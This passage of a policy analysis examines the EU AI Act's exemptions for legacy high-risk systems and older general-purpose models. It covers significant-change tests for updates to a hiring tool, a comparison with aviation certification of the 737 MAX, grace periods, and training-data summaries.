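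The recital sets no minimum number of sales or customers, so one licence sold in Malta in November 2027 would be enough to exempt unlimited sales across the EU. Testing would not be enough, because under the Act real-world tests take place before a system is placed on the market.

The meaning of "lawfully" is less clear. An AI medical device sold without its medical device certificate would presumably not qualify for the exemption. A hiring tool is harder to classify if its developer broke data protection law when collecting the training data. A regulator could argue that this breach made the sale unlawful, or that it concerned only the earlier data collection.

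The phrase "type and model" also appears only in the recital. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rights, so a court could confine the exemption to individual copies. That seems unlikely, because the European Commission put nearly the same passage in its proposal and the Parliament and Council kept it, which leaves little doubt about what they intended.

### A hiring tool sold from 2027 onwards

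Suppose a provider sells a CV-screening tool to its first customer, a retail chain, in November 2027. Hiring is an Annex III use, and the rules for such uses begin on 2 December. The tool is therefore an existing system, and neither the provider nor the retailer has to meet the high-risk requirements.

In 2029 the provider sells the same tool, unchanged, to a bank and a logistics company. Neither had used it before the cut-off date, but both sales are exempt because the tool is the same type and model as the one already on the market by then. If the provider had significantly changed the tool in 2028, it would have had to comply with the Act before making either sale.

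Also in 2029, a public employment agency buys the tool to decide which jobseekers to put forward for vacancies. If the tool counts as intended for public authorities, the provider and the agency have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what its provider writes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that advertises to public employers, or describes the agency's use in its documentation, would struggle to deny that it intended the tool for public authorities. It could deny this more credibly if its materials mentioned only private companies and the agency had bought the tool through a reseller.

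The European Commission's draft guidelines address a similar problem, how to tell whether a provider intends a system for a high-risk use. Under the draft, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses too. Excluding those uses in the terms of service doesn't change this if the marketing promotes them. If regulators used the same test to decide whether a system is intended for public authorities, the 2030 deadline would cover most hiring tools marketed to employers of every kind. But the guidelines are still a draft and would not be binding even once final, and this part concerns risk categories rather than types of customer.

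The sale to the agency could also affect the private customers. The 2030 deadline applies to "providers and deployers" of systems intended for public authorities, without limiting the deployers to public ones. Since the agency, the bank, the retailer and the logistics company all use the same type and model, a regulator could argue that all four must comply. The provider could try to avoid this by adapting a separate edition for the public sector and continuing to sell the old design to companies, but it would then have to maintain two products. A provider with many public customers might find it cheaper to move everyone to the compliant version, which would in practice end the exemption for private customers.

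If the provider keeps two editions, the AI Act will entitle jobseekers passed over by the agency to an explanation, but not applicants rejected by the bank, even if both editions rank candidates the same way.

### The duties that fall away

Under Article 111(2), only the Act's bans apply to operators of an exempt system. The exemption therefore also removes duties outside Chapter III, such as monitoring a system after sale. These are the most important duties for a tool like the one in the example.

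| Who is exempt | Duty | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Risk management | Identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them throughout the system's life |
| Provider | Data quality | Check training and test data for errors, gaps and bias |
| Provider | Logging | Build the system so that it automatically records events while it runs |
| Provider | Registration | Enter the system in the EU's public database |
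| Deployer | Human oversight | Give trained people the authority to oversee the system |
| Deployer | Rights impact assessment | Assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use |
| Deployer | Explanations | Explain the system's role in a decision to an affected person who asks |

The provider's duties also include technical documentation, instructions for deployers, and an assessment before sale that shows the system meets the requirements.

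Even without the exemption, not every deployer would have had all the duties in the table. The rights impact assessment applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. The retailer in the example would not need one even for a new hiring tool, so the exemption does not deprive its applicants of an assessment. But it does spare a bank from assessing an existing credit-scoring system, which the bank would otherwise have had to do.

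Data protection law may still require the bank to assess how it handles personal data. But *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the network European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and other organisations, argues that this is a poor substitute. Such assessments concern personal data, and in practice most organisations concentrate on keeping it secure. The assessments may miss harm that comes from the design of a system or from automating a decision at all.

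The provider's exemption also makes it harder for a deployer to act responsibly by choice. Suppose the retailer wants a manager to check the hiring tool's recommendations, although no law requires it. To do this well, the manager needs to know how accurate the tool is, where it tends to fail and what it did in a particular case. The provider of a new tool must describe its accuracy and likely failures in the instructions and build in logging. The provider of an exempt tool can decline to do either, and the retailer's only leverage is its contract.

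The EU database is meant to show the public which high-risk systems are on the market, but providers of exempt systems do not have to register them. Regulators will therefore have no official list of exempt systems, and nobody will be able to count them reliably. A provider could register voluntarily, but that would draw attention to a product that does not have to meet the Act's standard.

### The dispute over permanent gaps

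The European Commission said the postponement was needed because standards were late and authorities and certification bodies were missing. It also argued that keeping the original date would raise compliance costs too much. The European Parliament and Council gave the same reasons in the recitals of the Omnibus. In January 2026 Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, told a parliamentary committee that the Omnibus would give "a bit more time" for standards and guidance. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports her remarks and notes that more than 110 EU-based businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause.

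The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but Europe's standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026, when the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's briefing. Providers can comply without the standards, but a system that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without them, a small company has to work out for itself what counts as suitable data or adequate oversight under the law.

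Critics accept that the standards were late but object to the consequences of the delay. Soares interviewed several of them for the website Tech Policy Press in April 2026, before the final agreement. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the exemption "a loophole". Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said that a hiring system, for example, could stay "outside the AI Act indefinitely" if it was launched before 2 December 2027. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected that many high-risk systems would never have to comply.

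The critics are right that the adopted text does not require an unchanged system in private use to comply, in 2030 or later. It is hard to predict how many systems will stay exempt for long, because that depends on how often providers change their designs and which changes count as significant.

The official reasons support postponing the rules much better than they support moving the cut-off date. Lawmakers could have postponed the rules and left the cut-off date alone. A provider that launched a hiring tool in 2027 would then have had until December of that year to make it comply. If that was too little time, lawmakers could have added a grace period, as they did for public authorities. That grace period ends in 2030, which suggests that lawmakers thought providers could adapt existing systems within a few years, at least for public customers, and the technical work is much the same when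 the customer is a bank.

One argument for the exemption is that, without it, companies might have to rebuild products they launched before the standards existed. Some would wait for the standards instead, which would keep useful products off the market. Public authorities also have powers over people that private companies lack, which is a reason to treat their systems more strictly. But neither point explains why the exemption has no end date.

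The Commission did not publish a full impact assessment of its proposal. It said the amendments were technical and left no policy options that it could meaningfully test and compare. This is unconvincing for the exemption, at least, because keeping the cut-off date at August 2026 was an obvious alternative. The choice of date affected every high-risk system launched in the following sixteen months or two years. EDRi also criticised the lack of a proper assessment, and argued that the Commission should have dealt with late standards through timely guidance and better-resourced authorities instead of reopening the law.

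### Will companies release systems early?

Lagodinsky, Vranken and EDRi warn that the exemption rewards companies for launching before the deadline. Lagodinsky expects the incentive to be strongest for the riskiest systems, because these have the most obligations to avoid. Kaplow predicted that people would act early to qualify for any exemption that lawmakers announce in advance, and the AI Act makes this unusually easy, since a single sale before the deadline is enough to qualify.

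But a company that sells a rough prototype in November 2027, just before the cut-off date, will lose the exemption if finishing the product means changing its design significantly. An early launch is also worth much less to a company that expects to rebuild its product soon than to one with a long-lived product, such as a credit-scoring system. Customers may further reduce the incentive to launch early. A large employer worried about discrimination claims may prefer a tool that meets the Act's requirements, and could insist on this in its contract.

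As of December 2026, the race to release early is still a prediction, and neither Soares nor EDRi names a company that has brought a launch forward. The lack of examples is weak evidence about what will happen, because companies that want to qualify for the exemption still have a year to release systems for Annex III uses and longer for regulated products.

Companies appear to be preparing to use the exemption. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, written before the Omnibus passed, advises companies to record a system's design before the cut-off date, including its training data and methods, typical inputs and outputs, decision thresholds and technical setup. The company can then show later which design the exemption protects. The firm also recommends reviewing every later update, however minor it seems. A company that follows this advice is planning to keep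 its exemption, but the exemption may well not have affected when it launched its product. Its record will also contain some of the information that the Act requires from providers of new systems, though the company has no duty to show it to a regulator in advance.

A rush would be hard to measure because exempt systems don't have to appear in the EU database. Researchers could count product announcements and compare the months before December 2027 with the months after. A peak followed by a drop would fit the critics' prediction, but the drop alone would not prove it, since the cost of complying could also lead some companies to cancel products or launch them outside the EU.

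## Which updates end the exemption

An exempt system stays exempt until its design changes significantly, but the EU AI Act does not define a significant change. Recital 177 describes the term as "equivalent in substance" to "substantial modification", which the Act does define. Lawmakers wrote that definition for systems that have passed a conformity assessment, the pre-sale check that a new high-risk system meets the requirements. The definition is hard to apply to exempt systems because they never needed this assessment.

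### The test, step by step

Article 3(23) covers changes made after a system goes on the market or into use. For a new high-risk system, the test has three steps:

1. Did the provider foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment? If so, it is not a substantial modification.
2. If not, does the change affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements? If so, it is substantial.
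3. If compliance is unaffected, does the change alter the intended purpose that the assessment covered? If so, it is still substantial.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, traces this test to EU product safety law. Under the Commission's general guide to that law, the Blue Guide, a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk.

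The second step is hard to apply to an exempt system. Read literally, it would let a provider whose tool always fell short rebuild it freely, because a change can't affect compliance that never existed. This would reward the providers of the worst systems. It makes more sense to compare how well the tool would have met the requirements before the change with how well it would meet them afterwards.

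Exempt systems have no initial assessment to compare a change with, and the Act does not explain how to fill this gap. Schnurr points out the same problem for general-purpose AI systems. The provider of a new system, by contrast, can describe future updates in its assessment and later make them without a fresh one. Article 43(4) applies the same idea to systems that keep learning from use, if the provider has set the limits of that learning in advance and documented them.

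On a strict reading, the exception for planned changes doesn't help an exempt provider, because no assessment covered its planned changes. A looser reading would accept a substitute, such as an update plan written before the cut-off date. The words "in substance" give this reading some support, since they don't require an identical test. Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act beyond high-level overviews* also reports that the available explanations refer to unforeseen or unplanned changes in design, although the law firm calls the requirement "obscure". But nobody reviews such a plan, and a provider could write that it expects to replace every component. A regulator that accepted these plans would have good reason to require that they list specific updates and set measurable limits.

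A provider of a hiring tool could also voluntarily carry out its own conformity assessment before December 2027 and list its planned updates in it, since biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need an outside body to do the assessment. It is unsettled whether a voluntary assessment would count, and a provider that has already done this work has little left to gain from the exemption.

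Lawyers also disagree about how closely the two terms match. SRD Rechtsanwälte argues that the exemption depends on the original design, so the criteria for other changes under the Act offer guidance but do not apply exactly. That is hard to reconcile with Recital 177, though it fits the wording of Article 111(2), which mentions only "designs". Recital 39 of the AI Omnibus is unclear about minor corrections, because it protects further copies while the design "remains unchanged" but requires full compliance after a "significant change". Article 111(2) itself requires a significant change, so a minor correction should leave the exemption intact.

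*Article 96*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as planned. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk classification restate the exemption but give no example of a significant change. In June, Schnurr still described the guidance on modifications as forthcoming.

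### Five updates to one hiring tool

Suppose the CV-screening tool first sold in November 2027 runs on another company's language model, and the tool's provider is considering five updates in 2029.

| Update | Likely to end the exemption? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | No | Whether it also changes the software architecture |
| Retraining on newer data with the same method | Disputed | How far the results shift |
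| New decision threshold | Usually not, if the tool already let users adjust it | Whether a large shift in results is enough |
| New version of the language model | Often | How differently the new model behaves |
| New intended use | Probably | Whether a change of purpose is a change of design |

Security patches are the easiest case. The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, defines substantial modification using the same structure as the AI Act. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, a compliance vendor's guide, reports the Commission's example of a smart TV that was sold before that law's cut-off date and stays exempt after a later bug fix. The example isn't binding for AI systems, but its reasoning applies well to them.

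A patch that forces the provider to rebuild the tool on a different platform is more likely to end the exemption. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. SRD Rechtsanwälte includes "adjustments to the operating software" among potentially substantial changes, a phrase that could cover almost any patch if read broadly.

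Commentators disagree most clearly about retraining. Sysart's *Substantial Modification Management* treats retraining within documented limits as a standard change, while Compliance Kit's *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)* lists retraining on new data as substantial. Both are vendors' guides with no legal authority. Schnurr discusses a tool that an employer retrains on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. He does not say whether this retraining is substantial, but suggests asking whether accuracy, bias or robustness has changed significantly.

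The provider can argue that the design is unchanged because the architecture, the training method and the kind of data are the same. But models trained the same way can behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start. The models scored about equally well on ordinary tests but diverged on harder ones, such as eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. The provider therefore has to measure the effects of retraining. If the results barely change, the provider has a strong argument that the exemption survives. The special rule for systems that keep learning may not help, because Recital 128 describes systems that adapt automatically, and here the provider retrains the tool and releases a new version.

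Changing a hiring tool's decision threshold can alter who gets an interview without changing the code or training data. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply. With a threshold of 60, the tool shortlists 200 men and 180 women, so women succeed at 90% of the men's rate. With a threshold of 75, it shortlists 80 men and 48 women, so women succeed at 60% of the men's rate. Schnurr agrees that a threshold can shift a system's risks, and describes an employer that changes it through settings the vendor supplied. If those settings were part of the original design, using them is hard to call a design change. That argument is weaker if the provider replaces a fixed threshold, and SRD Rechtsanwälte lists thresholds among the features that define a protected design.

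Who makes the adjustment also matters. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. An employer that goes well beyond the supplied settings could therefore take on the provider's duties. The Act doesn't state whether other customers would also lose the exemption. That would be odd, since their copies would be unchanged.

The fourth update may not be the provider's choice, because suppliers retire old language models and a tool that reaches a model over the internet has to switch when that happens. The test in Article 111(2) is only whether a system is "subject to" significant changes, so the provider can't safely argue that somebody else made the change. Schnurr considers a swap that significantly affects a hiring tool's accuracy and finds that whether it counts depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated it. Sysart regards updates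 within the same model family as unlikely to be substantial.

A shared family name is weak evidence that two models behave alike. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the later version responded less well to prompts to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. Those models are long out of date, and the task has little to do with hiring, but the comparison shows how much a model's behavior can change in three months under the same product name.

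Average accuracy can also hide changes that matter to individual applicants. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) found cases that an older language model got right and its successor got wrong across a range of tasks and updates. If two versions of the hiring tool each make the right yes-or-no decision for 90% of applicants but err on different people, they disagree about 20% of applicants. A provider that wants to keep its exemption after a model swap should therefore compare the two versions' decisions for each applicant.

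A provider might give the tool a new intended use, for example by marketing it for deciding which employees to promote. Schnurr assumes that a move from one use listed in Annex III to another is substantial. He is less sure about expansion within a single use, such as extending a tool from entry-level retail jobs to every vacancy in the company. Compliance Kit goes further and counts expansion from the German-speaking countries to the whole EU as substantial.

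The provider's best defence is the word "designs" in Article 111(2). Recital 177 refers to changes in "design or intended purpose", but the article and the Omnibus recital both omit purpose. The provider could argue that unchanged software has an unchanged design, whatever its customers do with it. This argument would probably fail, because a change of purpose is half of the definition that Recital 177 adopts. A regulator could also argue that the promotion tool is a separate high-risk system that first went on the market in 2029.

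### Who decides, and on what evidence

The provider decides first, and it can classify an update as minor without asking permission or telling anyone. The authority that supervises the system can disagree, and a dispute could then go to court. For most hiring tools, that authority will be a national one. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office generally supervises the tool instead if the same company or corporate group developed both the tool and the underlying general-purpose model.

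To defend its decision, a provider needs evidence of what the tool was like on the cut-off date. SRD Rechtsanwälte recommends keeping anonymised sample inputs that show how the system behaves, as well as technical records. An archived copy of the software would be better still. The provider could also store a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash would show that the 2029 software is identical to the 2027 version, provided an independent party had recorded the date of the original.

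A hash can't show whether a difference is significant, because correcting one typing error changes it as completely as replacing the model does. To find out, the provider would have to run the old and new versions on the same set of CVs and compare scores, shortlists and results for different groups. If the language model runs only on a supplier's servers, the provider has no copy to hash, and the test may be impossible to rerun once the supplier retires the old version. Contracts that fix the model version and require notice of changes would help.

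A regulator starts with much less information, because it has no register of exempt systems and may find no logs. It could look for changes in release notes, archived sales pages and customers' contracts. It could also submit the same fictional CVs every few months, much as Chen, Zaharia and Zou did with their questions. A sudden shift in the results would justify further questions, but it would not prove a change in design, because an employer may have adjusted the settings and some language models give different answers to the same input. The method also needs a baseline, so an authority that wants to know in 2030 whether a popular tool has changed should test it before December 2027.

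### The incentive to leave a system unimproved

Suppose a correction that makes the hiring tool fairer to older applicants costs €30,000, and bringing the whole tool into compliance costs €300,000. If the correction counts as a significant change, the provider has to pay for both, a total of €330,000. The provider may reasonably decide to leave the tool as it is. Researchers found the same caution among owners of old coal plants.

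The problem is smaller for systems that have already passed an assessment because, under the Blue Guide, their providers don't have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. An exempt provider may have no earlier tests to reuse, so even a narrow improvement can require a full assessment.

Schnurr warns regulators that too broad a reading would discourage providers from improving their systems, and wants routine updates not to trigger the rules. Regulators could achieve this by counting only changes that create or increase risk, as the Blue Guide does. A provider could then make the correction for older applicants without losing the exemption. But a provider could also keep improving an exempt tool for years without ever bringing it up to the Act's standard, and a change that helps one group can harm another.

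Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, while acknowledging the extra burden. This would address gradual redesign, but exempt providers would need to keep the old version for comparison, which the Act doesn't require them to do. It would also give providers near the limit more reason to hold back improvements, since further updates could end their exemption.

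It's too early to measure any of this. Discrimination law, customer complaints and competition will push providers to update their products anyway. The incentive to do nothing will probably be strongest for a tool that sells steadily, has few serious competitors and would be expensive to bring into compliance.

### How aviation handles changed designs

Aircraft makers face the same choice, because they can sell new versions of a design for half a century. Under the US rule, 14 CFR 21.101, a changed aircraft must normally meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The manufacturer may use older standards if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that the change is not significant. The FAA must consider the change together with all relevant earlier ones. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general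 configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold.

Parts of a system that a significant change doesn't affect can stay under the old standards. Affected parts can too, if meeting the new standards would add little safety or be impractical. This discourages improvements less than the AI Act's all-or-nothing trigger does.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the limits of the rule. The FAA approved it in 2017 as an amendment to a certificate from 1967. Its larger engines sat further forward and changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it before the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

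The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the certification documents it submitted. The panel recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, because the existing process concentrated on the altered parts. The FAA already had to consider earlier changes together, so a cumulative test like the one Schnurr proposes for AI would not be enough if reviewers looked at each component separately.

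A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary took a more favourable view of the process in January 2020, concluding that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would not have produced a safer aircraft. This is a good reason not to blame the old certificate for everything. The reliance on one sensor and the mistaken assumptions about how pilots would react were failures of design and review, and newer standards do little to prevent such failures if the people applying them don't understand the change they are reviewing.

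Boeing also used an exception to avoid part of a newer standard on crew alerts, arguing that compliance was impractical for the old design. In 2020 Congress set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could no longer certify airliners without modern alerting systems. In 2022 Congress lifted that deadline for the two MAX versions still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements.

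According to the House transportation committee's final report, from September 2020, Boeing employees at a 2013 meeting recorded the concern that calling the MCAS software a new function could increase certification and pilot training requirements. They proposed treating it as an addition to an existing system. The provider of an exempt hiring tool would have a similar reason to call a new ranking method a minor update, and unlike Boeing, it could release the update without a regulator's approval.

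## The grace period for general-purpose AI models

Providers of older general-purpose models have little reason to pass off a major change as a minor update, because their exemption ends on a fixed date. Under Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act, a provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027. The deadline is the same whether or not the provider updates the model. Lawmakers moved many other dates in the AI Omnibus but kept this one.

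Until the deadline, the provider has none of the duties that apply to newer models. If the model is advanced enough to pose systemic risks, the provider also has until August 2027 to start evaluating it, protecting it against theft and reporting serious incidents. Suppose a company released one such model in July 2025 and another in September, and each caused a serious incident in 2026. The company would have to report only the September model's incident to the AI Office.

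The extra two years don't seem to have caused a rush of early releases. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* points out that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off date. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August. The AI Office could not fine anyone until August 2026, so missing the cut-off by a few days had little consequence for these companies at first.

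### No duty to retrain

Some duties are hard to meet for a model that already exists. A provider must have a copyright policy that respects website owners' opt-outs from text and data mining. If a developer ignored such opt-outs when it scraped the web in 2022, the only sure remedy is to delete the pages and retrain the model. Meta used about 31 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating that training would cost more than $60 million.

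Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers of older models don't have to retrain them or make them unlearn data if the provider cannot undo past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must disclose and justify each such case in its copyright policy and in its public summary of the training data. For example, it might explain that it kept no list of the sites it crawled before 2023 and cannot reconstruct one. The Commission's *General FAQ* allows gaps in the summary only where the provider cannot fill them "despite best efforts".

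The guidelines don't define a disproportionate burden, so each provider will initially decide whether its own burden qualifies. But the relief doesn't excuse a provider from assessing systemic risks by August 2027, and it doesn't affect copyright law, so authors can still sue.

Machine unlearning means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. Current methods can stop a model from reciting a book or answering questions on a topic, but the knowledge often remains in the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Rounding the models' internal numbers to four bits, a common way to make a model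 cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83%.

Leaving the data out from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) removed texts relevant to biological weapons before training. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, though they could still use such information when a user supplied it in the prompt. The provider of an existing model can't use this method without retraining, so the Commission had good reason not to demand complete removal. It could still have required providers to suppress particular outputs where that is cheap.

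### When a model counts as new

The Act doesn't define when a changed model becomes a different one, and the European Commission answers this differently for the original provider and for everyone else. For the original provider, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider later does to the model, whether before or after release, is treated as part of the same model.

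An outside company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training computation for the modification as an indication of such a change. For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, the threshold is 1×10^25.

| Who modifies the model | Added operations | Share of original | Result |
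|---|---|---|---|
| Outside company | 0.9×10^25 | 30% | No new provider |
| Outside company | 1.2×10^25 | 40% | The company becomes the provider of the modified model |
| Original provider | 1.2×10^25 | 40% | Still the same model |

The outside company that adds 1.2×10^25 operations also takes on the duties for systemic risk, because the original model was above the Act's threshold of 10^25. It must notify the Commission and assess the modified model's risks, but its documentation and data summary need to cover only the modification. The law firm Clifford Chance concludes in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* that these duties should apply even if the original was an old model, provided the modification came on or after 2 August 2025. So an outside company that made this change in 2026 had to comply at once, while the original provider could do the same amount of training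 and wait until August 2027 to comply.

The difference exists because the original provider is already responsible for the model and must keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date, but can't foresee how someone else's large modification will change the risks. This reasoning is weaker during the grace period, when the original provider of an old model doesn't have to update anything.

The threshold is also less exact than it looks in the table. The European Commission accepts estimates of computation with a 30% margin of error, so a company that reports 0.9×10^25 operations may have used more than 1×10^25. If an outsider doesn't know how much computation the original model took and can't estimate it, a lower threshold applies, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 0.33×10^25. The company that added 0.9×10^25 would then be well over the limit, only because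 the original provider had kept its figure secret.

Computation is an imperfect measure of how much a model has changed, because further training far below the threshold can greatly alter what the model can do. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier base model, V3, using about 5% of the GPU-hours that V3 had taken. R1 solved 80% of the problems from a US mathematics competition, against 39% for the ordinary chat version of V3. An outside company that improved V3 in the same way would have stayed far below the one-third threshold. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold for now and says it may change its approach.

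### Can a new release inherit an old date?

The grace period covers an old model throughout its "entire lifecycle", according to the European Commission. If a provider released a model in June 2025 and an improved version in 2026, built on the same pre-training run, the two are one model on the Commission's reading, and the 2026 version also has until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance considers this argument plausible, unless the new version comes from a new large pre-training run, which would create a new model.

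The Commission had considered a stricter rule. Clifford Chance reports that earlier working documents applied the one-third threshold to original providers too. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick, also records that under the draft, a company could create a new model by modifying its own. The final version is simpler to apply, since nobody has to add up the computation in a long series of updates, but it makes it much easier for updated models to inherit the grace period.

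A court could still disagree. The guidelines aren't binding, and Recital 97 of the Act says that providers' models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", without limiting this to outsiders. The boundary of a pre-training run can also be unclear. A company might start a large new run from an old model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or train a small model to imitate a large one. The Commission acknowledges that such techniques make it hard to tell where one model ends, so it reads "model" broadly.

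Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 three days after the cut-off date as an upgrade to Claude Opus 4, which dates from May 2025. If both came from the same pre-training run, Anthropic can claim the older date for Opus 4.1. But *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, lists Opus 4.1 among the models that should already have a public summary, though it describes this analysis as preliminary. Outsiders can't tell whether the older date applies, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

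OpenAI has been more explicit about some of its models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives a market date of 11 December 2025, states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, and applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) use the same wording for models released on 23 April and 3 September 2026 respectively. OpenAI therefore treats the three as separate models, even though their names suggest a single series, and does not claim an earlier market date for any of them.

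But none of the three summaries lists the later releases it covers. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.4 Nano, and a reader can't tell whether the full-size GPT-5.4 belongs with that model or with GPT-5.2. The three versions of GPT-5.6 raise the same problem. AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) records Luna as a new model with its own summary, but the lab found none for Sol or Terra. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) acknowledges that Sol may not need one if OpenAI built it from Luna. Version numbers don't reliably show which releases belong to the same model lifecycle, and only the provider knows which ones share a pre-training run.

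GPT-5 came out soon after the cut-off date. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had not broadly released a new frontier model from a successful full-scale pre-training run since GPT-4o in May 2024. If that is right, OpenAI could argue that GPT-5 continues a 2024 model and has until August 2027 to comply. The AI Accountability Lab does not list GPT-5 among the models with summaries or among those missing one, and gives no reason.

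Inheriting an older model's date helps a provider less here than it would for a high-risk system. A model released in 2026 under that date must still comply by 2 August 2027, so the advantage shrinks every month. A provider that wants to stay competitive will probably need a new pre-training run before long anyway.

### Retirement and open weights

Before the deadline, developers will retire many of the older models that they run on their own servers, usually because newer ones are better or cheaper.

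| Model | First release | Retirement | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | February 2024 | September 2025 | 19 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | October 2025 | 16 months |
| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |

If a model released on 1 August 2025 lasted as long as Claude 3 Opus, it would retire around the start of June 2027, two months before its provider had to comply. For models like these, turnover closes most of the gap even without a legal requirement. Four models are a small sample, though, and retirement isn't always complete. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available to software developers at the time. Anthropic decided to keep offering Claude 3 Opus to paying subscribers after its official retirement.

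A company can also retire a model without revealing anything about it. An author who wants to know whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from their books may never see a summary of its training data, because Anthropic withdrew the model before one was due. Summaries for newer models can fill part of this gap. The one for GPT-5.2 covers web pages that OpenAI collected from about 2018 onwards, some of which it may have used for earlier models too. According to the summary, OpenAI also trained GPT-5.2 partly on text and other data generated by its GPT-4 family of models. An old model can therefore influence newer ones after it has left the market, while the sources of its own training data remain undisclosed.

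Developers can't retire open-weight models in this way, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computers. A developer can later delete the official download page, but not the copies people have already made. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, will still work in 2035 for anyone who has the files and the hardware.

Meta trained that model with about 3.8×10^25 operations, so by August 2027 it has to meet the duties for systemic risk as well as the basic ones. Meta can publish a summary and test the model for dangerous capabilities, but it can't add a new safeguard to copies that other people hold. Those people can also remove safeguards or restore knowledge that Meta tried to make the model unlearn. An outside company could train the model further with up to 1.27×10^25 operations without reaching the indicative threshold for becoming a provider.

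A smaller open model is exempt from most documentation duties if it doesn't pose systemic risks and has a genuinely open licence. Its provider needs only a copyright policy and a training data summary. Microsoft has already published summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, small models from 2023, according to the AI Accountability Lab, so providers can produce summaries for old models well before the deadline. It is less clear whether these duties still apply if a provider abandons an open model before August 2027. The European Commission counts a model's use as part of its lifecycle, which suggests that they continue as long as people run copies of the model, but the guidelines don't address the case directly.

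### Four months to mark AI-generated content

Lawmakers gave providers much less time to mark AI-generated content. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added Article 111(4), which gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The European Commission had proposed a deadline two months later.

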